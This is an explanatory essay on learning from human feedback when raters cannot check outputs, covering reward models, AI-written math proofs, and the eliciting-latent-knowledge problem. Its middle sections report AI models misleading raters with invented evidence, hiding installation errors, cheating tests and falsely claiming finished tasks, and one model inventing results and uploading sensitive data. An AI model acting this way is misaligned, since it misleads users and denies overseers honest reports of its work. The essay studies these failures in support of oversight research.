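# Learning from human feedback when people cannot check the outputs

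## How models learn from human judgement, and where that judgement runs out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a rule that defines a good answer but expect people to recognise a good answer when they see it, as with a helpful reply or a fair summary. People compare outputs, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Most chat assistants have been trained with some version of RLHF.

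The method depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. On some tasks they can't, because the bad output looks just as good or better. This problem can arise even when there are plenty of willing raters and no law or privacy rule prevents them from rating the outputs.

### The training loop

Training begins with a language model that can already write fluently. Developers collect prompts like those users send and have the model write two outputs for each. A rater reads both and picks the better one. Developers prefer comparisons to scores out of ten because two people who use a ten-point scale differently will often agree on which output is better.

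The choices go into fitting a reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score *r*. The usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives output A a score of 1.5 and output B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. If the rater picked A, the fitting procedure moves the two scores a little further apart. If the rater picked B, it moves them closer together, and by a larger amount because the prediction was further off. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best predict what raters choose. An output's *ground truth* is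 the correct verdict on it, whether or not anyone available can determine that verdict. The formula has no term for ground truth, so a rater's choice moves the scores by the same amount whether or not it is correct.

In the last stage the model writes outputs to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No person needs to read any of this, which is why the stage can run at a scale that human rating never could. Developers subtract a penalty from each score:

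training signal = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives the output, p_start is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is a constant the developers choose. With β at 0.1, an output that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.3 points. The reward model learned from comparisons of fairly ordinary outputs, so its scores become less trustworthy the more the new outputs differ from those.

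*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used this kind of loop on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed the supervision problem, which it called "scalable oversight", among five research problems. It was mostly concerned with work that people could judge but lacked the resources to check every time. Its running example was a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside a lost phone. The owner could judge any particular case but not every case, so the robot had to learn from occasional checks. By 2018 the concern had shifted to checks that people could not perform at all. That year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind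 proposed breaking hard questions into smaller ones, having two models argue before a judge, and giving raters AI assistants. The term now covers methods that help people supervise systems on tasks they could not judge unaided.

### Who can check what

A program can check some outputs without a human judge, for example by running code against its tests or confirming that a number solves an equation. Developers can then train a model directly on the result. Other outputs need a person to check them, but almost anyone can do it, as when a reply should be in French.

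Only experts can check some outputs, and they need time to do it. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge for AI systems made up of ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that AI systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts who read the proofs found only two correct. OpenAI thought at least six of its own attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those.

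Some outputs also can't be checked by anyone when it matters. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report on whether an advanced AI system would behave well once deployed. A developer cannot safely test this by putting the system where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much they can infer from it about the system itself.

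Bowkis and colleagues classify tasks by two separate distinctions, rather than on a single scale from easy and precise to hard and vague. A *crisp* task has clear criteria for success, while a *fuzzy* task lacks them, so reasonable experts may disagree. Either kind can be *hard to supervise*, which means that human judgement of the output is systematically flawed: raters share the same mistakes, so hiring more of them does not average the mistakes away.

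| | People judge the output reliably | People's judgement is systematically flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp** | A short program that must pass a set of tests | A persuasive 200-page proof with a false step that its readers tend to miss |
| **Fuzzy** | Whether a photograph shows a bus | Whether a pile of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe |

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a picture of a bus, which people can recognise even though nobody can write an exact rule for what makes it one. Everyone agrees on what would make a long proof correct (each step follows from the ones before), but a reader can still miss a step that doesn't follow. When the criteria are this clear, the output can in principle be rewritten in a form that a program can check. A safety report has no such form. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about tasks like this, where the criteria are unclear and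 human judgement is unreliable. They conclude that developers will have to either train on easier material and rely on the skill carrying over, or find ways to improve the judgement.

### Why a person cannot tell

Length is perhaps the most common reason people cannot check an output. A rater with twenty minutes cannot check a 200-page argument or a large change to a software project, and will judge it by the parts they read.

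More time does not help a rater who lacks the training. Expertise also transfers less than an outsider might expect, and a specialist in one branch of mathematics may know little more than a layman about another.

Sometimes a rater is competent to judge the work but cannot see the relevant fact. A model that works for hours on a coding task ends with a short message about what it did, and that message may be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. A rater who reads only the final message cannot identify those samples.

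The correct answer can also come too late to use in training. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and a panel of the best of them would have approved a paper that relied on it. Michelson and Morley's experiment came in 1887 and special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues take the episode as evidence that expert judgement can fail across a whole field and that later experiments usually correct the error. But developers cannot wait eighteen years for a training label. In the case that concerns Bowkis and colleagues, a mistaken safety report leads to the release of a dangerous system, and the correction could come only after the harm.

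The last reason is that an output may rely on concepts its readers don't have. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written safety assessments to drift towards unfamiliar ideas and structures, and perhaps towards arguments that no human can follow. This is still mostly a forecast. Such outputs are also easy to confuse with badly written ones, which are already common.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be an easier case, since it has an agreed standard of correctness and, increasingly, software that can apply it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a model it had not released had produced 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems, and that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the families and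 special cases for another 27%.

About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs explicitly enough that a computer can check every step. The rest were in prose, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. A sign error had broken the argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen more, and some of the changes repaired proofs. The sign error was caught only after publication, and accounts differ on who caught it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's late-November round-up, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026),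 credits unnamed experts.

Outsiders have made slow progress reading the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and a leading figure in the Lean community, looked at thirty connected with his field and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the more prominent families to extract their ideas, but did not try to certify them. Some of the manuscripts ran to 170 or 200 pages, and OpenAI's own catalogue of the formal proofs marked their review status as "unchecked". Another mathematician, writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), described a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it if he had received it as a journal editor. His reaction does not show whether the proof was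 right. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

AI reviewers have taken on part of the reading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking system called OSVerify that found a nontrivial mistake in every one of eleven OpenAI preprints, which may overlap with the 722. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes. Experts confirmed them, and the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a flawed proof, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, and OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the repaired proof. A clean report from an AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct. This presumably applies to OSVerify too, since errors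 it missed would not appear among these cases.

The Lean proofs are better supported. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, independently compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects to measure how they were built. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A human reader has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, and according to Leech and colleagues, no one had confirmed this as of 10 October. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points to one manuscript in the collection where the two differ. The written theorem requires a two-dimensional complex (a shape assembled from triangles), but the Lean version drops this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

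OpenAI's earlier paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, published in September and separate from the 722, has a similar problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code often assumes stronger conditions than the corresponding results in OpenAI's paper, so the computer has checked weaker claims than the paper makes. The mismatch may not matter much. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of it, told an interviewer that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

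Mistakes of this kind are common even among careful people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains theorems from fifty papers, translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. AI audits later found mistakes in eleven of the fifty. Formal proof greatly reduces what a person has to read, from 200 pages to one statement and its definitions, but people still get that part wrong fairly often.

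A developer training a model on problems like these could use a program to supply the reward where a Lean proof exists and someone has checked the statement. For the other manuscripts, the developer would have to wait months for a specialist or ask a rater to compare two long arguments and pick one. OpenAI has had the same difficulty with an even longer manuscript. In late October it said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, in 1,147 pages. OpenAI is keeping the proof private until a panel of five physicists settles how to handle it. The panel's members have said that, before anyone publishes the proof, they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

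## What a model learns when people rate answers they cannot check

A developer with no reliable judges can still collect ratings. Paid raters will choose between two 170-page proofs even if they cannot follow either one, and the developer can train a reward model on those choices as easily as on any others. The reward model learns which proofs raters approve of. Training against it then makes such proofs more common, including any kind of wrong proof that raters tend to approve of.

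### A worked example

Suppose half of a model's answers to hard questions are correct, 45% are plainly wrong and 5% are wrong but persuasive. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers, 30% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive wrong ones. With these invented numbers, the raters' approval is quite informative at the start, since 71% of the answers they approve are correct, compared with 50% of all answers.

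Let each round of training multiply the share of each kind by its approval rate, then rescale the shares so that they add up to 100%. In the first round the correct answers go to 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, the plainly wrong ones to 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135, and the persuasive wrong ones to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. These add up to 0.6325, so the new share of correct answers is 0.45 / 0.6325, or 71%. Repeating the step gives:

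| Rounds | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 63% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.3% | 12% | 90% |
| 20 | 77% | under 0.1% | 23% | 91% |
| 40 | 53% | under 0.1% | 47% | 92% |
| 60 | 28% | under 0.1% | 72% | 94% |

Over the first five rounds, the plainly wrong answers almost disappear and the share of correct answers rises to its peak of 88%. After that, the ratio of persuasive wrong answers to correct ones grows by a factor of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.056, every round, and the persuasive wrong answers outnumber the correct ones from round 43. Approval rises the whole time, so a developer who tracks only approval would have no reason to go back to the model from round 5.

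Real training doesn't proceed in rounds like these, but the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, β, has a similar effect to the number of rounds. If an output's score is the natural logarithm of its approval rate, the mix of outputs that maximises the penalised score is exactly the starting mix reweighted by approval rate 1/β times. A β of 0.2 gives the row for 5 rounds, and a β of 0.05 gives the row for 20. A strong enough penalty would stop the process near its best point, but the developer would need to know the ground truth to choose the right strength.

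The result depends on raters approving persuasive wrong answers more often (95%) than correct ones (90%). If they had approved only 85% of the persuasive wrong answers, those would have become rarer relative to correct answers in every round, and the model would have ended up giving mostly correct answers. Raters do approve correct answers more often on many tasks, including many fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues give writing as an example of a fuzzy task that people can supervise and that models already do well. This makes sense for most everyday writing, because how a paragraph reads to its audience is a large part of what makes it good.

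A model may also learn to make its correct answers more persuasive, which would raise their approval rate above 90%. It cannot do this on problems it cannot solve, because all its answers to them are wrong, and ratings can only favour the more convincing ones.

### What more raters can fix

Adding raters reduces random noise but does not correct a bias that the raters share. Suppose ten people rate each answer. The standard error of the measured approval rate is then about 9 percentage points for a typical correct answer and about 7 for a persuasive wrong one. If the wrong answer's true approval rate is 5 points higher, errors that large can easily make its measured rate lower. With a thousand raters per answer, both standard errors fall below 1 point, and the reward model can reliably rank the wrong answer above the correct one.

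Majority voting does somewhat better. When eleven raters vote independently, the majority approves only about 8% of the plainly wrong answers, down from 30%. But voting cannot correct a mistake that nearly all the raters make, so the majority also approves nearly every persuasive wrong answer, along with nearly every correct one. Because these two approval rates are almost equal, training stops favouring the persuasive errors but doesn't remove them, and they settle at about one answer in eleven.

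### A robot hand and two language models

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a small, early case of this. Raters watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects, and chose the better clip in each pair. The robot, trained on these choices, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and knew what information the raters lacked.

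Seven years later Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training would have the same effect on language models. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 3,700 words, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. There were 34 tests per problem on average.

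The models had about seven billion parameters each, which was small even for the time. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on the same kind of argument, and another against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they watched how raters checked programs and found that the raters wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

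Human raters then judged 250 outputs per task from the models before and after this training, without knowing which model had produced each output. The question task had 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

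| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the questions with the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The figures in the last column cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same problems.

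Raters' comments suggest how this happened. The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence included plausible statistics, and the model's arguments stuck to one answer instead of drifting between two. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters gave up reading it and relied on tests. On one problem, its program passed 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%. The rater approved the worse program because it passed every test the rater thought of, and rejected the better one when it failed the first test.

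Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since raters used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those from before training. Reinforcement learning in general doesn't explain it either. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the models gave more correct answers and misled raters far less.

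The experiment is a limited guide to present systems. Three minutes isn't enough to read a 3,700-word passage, but people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so raters could have checked these outputs with more time. The programming reward was also deliberately weak. A model that earns full reward for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests, so the question-answering result is stronger evidence. The programming result also comes from ten raters and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

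The same study also tested a way to detect flawed programs. Earlier researchers had used a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, to spot flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It scored 99.3% on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the probe, but their version did little better than chance on programs from ordinary training. Success at catching deception that researchers have planted may therefore be weak evidence that a method can catch errors that ratings have selected.

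### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters in that study had all the material but not enough time. Raters who see only an assistant's log or closing message face a different difficulty. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what training does in this situation.

They kept the usual formula for turning scores into choices but changed what goes into it. Raters form a belief about what probably happened, given what they saw, and choose the option that looks better on average under that belief. Training on such choices maximises how good the work appears. The difference between apparent and true performance can be written as

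apparent − true = overestimation − underestimation

where overestimation is the average amount by which raters overrate the model's work, and underestimation is the average amount by which they underrate it.

Lang and colleagues define two ways for training to go wrong, both relative to the truly optimal behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, overestimation and apparent performance both rise. In *overjustification*, underestimation falls but so does true performance, because the model puts effort into showing its work that should have gone into the work itself. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. Summarising last week's work in fifteen minutes would leave time to plan the next steps. If the student describes it in detail for the full hour, the adviser is better informed but there is no time left to plan.

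In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The installation may fail, and the assistant can run it in a way that discards any error messages. A rater who then finds nothing about CUDA in the log has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If raters mostly assume that it never tried, they will rate an empty log above one with an error, and training will favour hiding errors, which is a form of deceptive inflation.

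More suspicious raters would fix that case but create a different problem. When the assistant successfully installs NumPy, a Python library, no message appears by default. Suspicious raters conclude that the assistant skipped the installation, so training favours a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want. This is overjustification. If raters are too trusting, they take the missing message as a sign of success, and training favours skipping the installation.

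Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the truly best behaviour does not look best to raters and training settles on worse behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Suppose the best behaviour has a true value of 10 and an apparent value of 9, while the trained behaviour has a true value of 7 and an apparent value of 11. Apparent value minus true value has risen from −1 to +4. By the equation above, overestimation went up, underestimation went down, or both. More overestimation would be deceptive inflation, because apparent performance rose, and less underestimation would be overjustification, because true performance fell.

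A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could try to correct for those beliefs. In four small simulations with artificial raters, this correction produced the behaviour that was actually best in three, while standard training failed in all four. The correction failed in a version of the CUDA task, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. The ratings therefore give only an average value for the two cases, and more ratings cannot separate them. The correction also depends on knowing the raters' beliefs, which may vary from person to person. These toy problems don't show how often either failure happens in commercial systems.

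### Impossible tasks and false reports

Researchers can look for false reports in current models by setting a programming task that nobody can complete. Any claim of success is then false, so they don't have to judge the work. Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by default, tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 had the 29% rate of false claims mentioned earlier.

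The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI published it in the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report released with the model. Apollo had found lower rates in the two models before it, 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in any of Apollo's other tests for concealment. The two companies' figures also measure different things, since a model can try to cheat a test and then admit it.

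Failures of this sort are much rarer in ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a test on real coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. In about 1 in 400 tasks, the later model GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not have expected and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. The 1 in 400 rate includes other misbehaviour as well as false reports, and it can count only the cases that OpenAI's checks detected.

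These numbers don't establish that human ratings caused the behaviour, because developers also train coding models on automatic tests, and a test with a loophole rewards a program that exploits it. The mechanism is much the same, though, with the test in place of the rater.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, made a broader argument about scores in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. According to the summary he and Wiblin published with the lectures, current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

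The worked example shows how a penalty could fail in this way even if the model has no goals. If the raters become perfect at spotting plainly wrong answers and approve none of them, those answers vanish after one round, but the ratio of persuasive errors to correct answers changes exactly as before. Correct answers still fall to 28% after 60 rounds. Christiano's claim goes further. The example involves only selection among kinds of answer the model already gives, whereas a model with the goal of getting high scores might look for new ways to get them in situations unlike its training.

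### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

People also write to please their reviewers, and reviewers have always missed mistakes. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that the problem will be worse with AI-written research, mainly because of the selection process described above. Training on approval shapes a model's output more strongly than the wish to be published shapes a scientist's, so the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

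They also expect models to make mistakes that would not occur to a person, and that reviewers would therefore not look for. For example, a researcher testing whether a model secretly pursues its own aims has to keep it from realising that it is being tested. An AI agent setting up the experiment might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody sees it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so similar information could reach the model in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

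AI agents can also write papers much faster than people can read them, and reviewers who have to hurry will miss more mistakes. The papers may share faults, since copies of the same model have the same training. Suppose ten papers support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2 to the tenth power, about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption about how models behave, that chance could be as high as 20%. A reviewer could read each paper carefully, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

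These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the errors in current models' work are fairly easy to catch, and that models' written reasoning often reveals their intentions. They are concerned about harder tasks and more capable models.

### What later use can correct

Even if raters miss an error, somebody may run into it later. A program with a hidden fault eventually crashes, and an engineer who relies on a false result gets a part that doesn't fit. Physicists abandoned the aether in much the same way. This kind of later correction is probably the best reason to think that training on flawed ratings will often turn out tolerably well.

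The worked example suggests that users would need to discover only a small share of the persuasive errors in later use. If they find just over 5%, and the developer changes those approvals to rejections before the next round, the errors' effective approval rate falls from 95% to below 90%, and training favors correct answers in the long run.

But this assumes that users are equally likely to discover every persuasive error. Suppose instead that they always discover four-fifths of them and never discover the rest. The undiscovered kind starts at 1% of all answers but keeps its approval rate of 95%, so it still overtakes the correct answers, at round 73 instead of round 43. Correcting the errors that users find delays the problem but doesn't prevent it, because the errors they don't find keep becoming more common.

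How much goes undiscovered depends on the field. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where researchers can usually test a hypothesis, with psychology, where findings are harder to verify and mistakes can last longer. Safety assessments are the worst case because a mistake may be corrected only after harm has occurred.

Users who rate answers can also make the same mistakes as hired raters. Lang and colleagues point out that people who used ChatGPT to search the web could rate its answers thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the pages it had read. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train on those ratings. If an answer misreported a page convincingly, most users had no more reason to object than a hired rater would.

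## Why labels on checkable examples do not settle behaviour on uncheckable ones

If raters judge short programs correctly but often get long ones wrong, a developer can discard the ratings of long programs and train the reward model only on short ones, where every label is right. But the developer still wants to use the reward model on long programs, and correct labels on short programs do not determine how it will score long ones.

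D is the set of examples that people can judge reliably, and D* is the set of examples that matter but that people cannot judge reliably. For instance, D might be forecasts for past years, whose outcomes are known, and D* might be forecasts for the next decade. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an essay on one proposal for generalizing from D to D*, treats D* as "out of distribution", which means that its examples differ so much from the training data that nobody can be sure how a model trained on D will behave on them.

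### Two standard remedies

Machine learning has ways to cope with a difference between training data and the data a model meets later. One is to reweight the training examples so that their mix resembles the later data:

average error on D* = average over D of [p*(x) / p(x)] × error(x)

Here x is an example, p(x) is how common it is in D, and p*(x) is how common it is in D*. Suppose 80% of the programs in D are in Python and 20% are in C, while D* has half of each. The developer counts each C program 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times and each Python program 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times, which gives the same even split as D*.

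Reweighting can correct any difference between D and D* except the one that makes D* uncheckable, which here is length. If people cannot judge programs of more than 5,000 lines, D contains none, so p(x) is zero for them and there is nothing to reweight. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a program gets into D only if somebody can judge it.

Developers can also keep training a model on examples that come up in use, which is called online learning. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a promising way to maintain a model's performance as conditions change. But the new examples need labels, so it can keep a model up to date only on tasks that people can check. For D*, the only available labels come from people who cannot judge it, so online learning would reintroduce the ratings that the developer had just discarded.

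### Two functions that fit the same labels

Suppose people have correctly judged 10,000 short programs as working or faulty. A developer trains a model on 8,000 of these verdicts and keeps the other 2,000 for testing. On long programs, people would be fooled 30% of the time.

At least two functions fit all the training labels. One gives the true verdict on a program, and the other gives the verdict a person would reach. They agree on every short program because people are always right about those.

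| Function | Correct on short test programs | Correct on long programs | Agreement with people on long programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True verdict | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Person's verdict | 100% | 70% | 100% |

A perfect score on 2,000 short test programs puts the error rate on such programs below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. But both functions get that score, and testing two million more short programs would not tell them apart. Asking people to check the answers on long programs would favour the wrong function, since the second agrees with them every time and the first only 70% of the time.

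Bayes' rule makes the same point more generally:

odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the labels if the first function is right / probability of the labels if the second is right)

Both functions predict every label in D, so the fraction is 1 however large D is. If a trained model is closer to one function than the other, the reason must lie outside the labels, in the network's design or earlier training, or in the training algorithm's tendency to find some functions more easily. Researchers call such tendencies inductive biases.

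The developer in this example may be no better off than one who had kept the bad ratings. If the reward model has learned the second function, training against it favours persuasive wrong programs, just as training on people's ratings would.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents the best-known version of this problem as a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate. Part of the system, the *predictor*, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions that lead to footage people would approve of.

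Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted footage would look good, so the owner would approve. But the predictor could hardly get such footage right unless its calculations accounted for the camera no longer showing the real room, so the information the owner needs is somewhere in those calculations.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second part that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers could train it on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. These scenes make up D. D* contains scenes in which a much stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow.

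Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would answer every training question correctly. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person would conclude. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

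In the vault, the predictor has the information needed to answer correctly, but the simulator answers as if the predictor did not. A model can also fail on D* because the question is too hard for it, and then no training method can draw out the correct answer, because the model doesn't have it.

### Which reporter training would favour

Christiano and colleagues at first found it plausible that training would produce the direct translator. The predictor already models the scene, so translating from that model may be the most natural way to answer questions. They then looked for arguments that training would reliably produce the direct translator, and for counterexamples to each argument.

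Systematic mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people misjudge 100 of the 10,000 short programs because they all overlook the same kind of fault. The human simulator still matches every label, while a function that correctly judges every program matches only 9,900. Random mistakes would not favour the human simulator, since neither function can predict them.

A preference for simple functions may not favour the translator, even though the translator needs only to locate a few human concepts in the predictor and the simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons. The size of that model depends only on the person, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor described a room in terms of atoms, the translator could need a very long rule to work out how many people were in the room. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also reports Christiano's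 argument that giving the answer people would like best may be simpler than giving the true one, because it involves only things that people can check. The simulator may also be easier for a language model to learn, since the model has already learned a lot about what people believe by predicting what they write.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about favouring speed. The simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole scene to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. This helps the translator only if the training questions require a lot of computation from the simulator, and questions that people answer confidently may not. Still, Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of training questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

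"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers favouring reporters that use the predictor's early calculations, before it has produced any footage. This should favour the translator over the simulator, because only the simulator needs the footage. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, the reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter trained to rely on early calculations could therefore learn to report what people will believe, instead of using the later calculations that show whether the diamond is safe.

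Another idea is to add cases to D in which one person knows more than another. Suppose a camera has a hundred security flaws that people could find if they looked. The person operating the vault exploits the ninth, and an observer who checks three others sees nothing wrong. The operator can correctly label this as tampering, but a reporter that copies the observer will get it wrong. Similarly, a programmer could plant a bug in a long program and label the program faulty.

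This rules out the simple human simulator, but not a reporter that simulates a more patient person who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. D is larger, and the two functions now agree on more examples, but they can still differ outside D.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later report on a contest for solutions, discusses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The simulator must give the same answer in both, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also get that reward if its answers depended on the vault's temperature, or on anything else the camera doesn't show.

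This does not show that training would normally produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues gave up on a strategy as soon as they could describe one plausible case in which it failed, because they wanted methods that would still work on far more capable systems. In their cases, they also assume that the predictor reasons with a tidy network of probabilities, though they accept that real models are messier. A real reporter might well translate on some subjects and imitate people on others.

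### True tasks and training proxies

A model can also be trained on a different task from the one it is meant to perform. Bowkis and colleagues call the intended task the *true task*, and a related task that is easier to train for a *training proxy*. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts these results well may have learned a good deal about what makes models honest or dishonest, which should help it design experiments.

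They list three conditions for this to work:

1. Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
2. It continues to do so when the model moves from training to deployment.
3. The model's performance itself holds up after the move.

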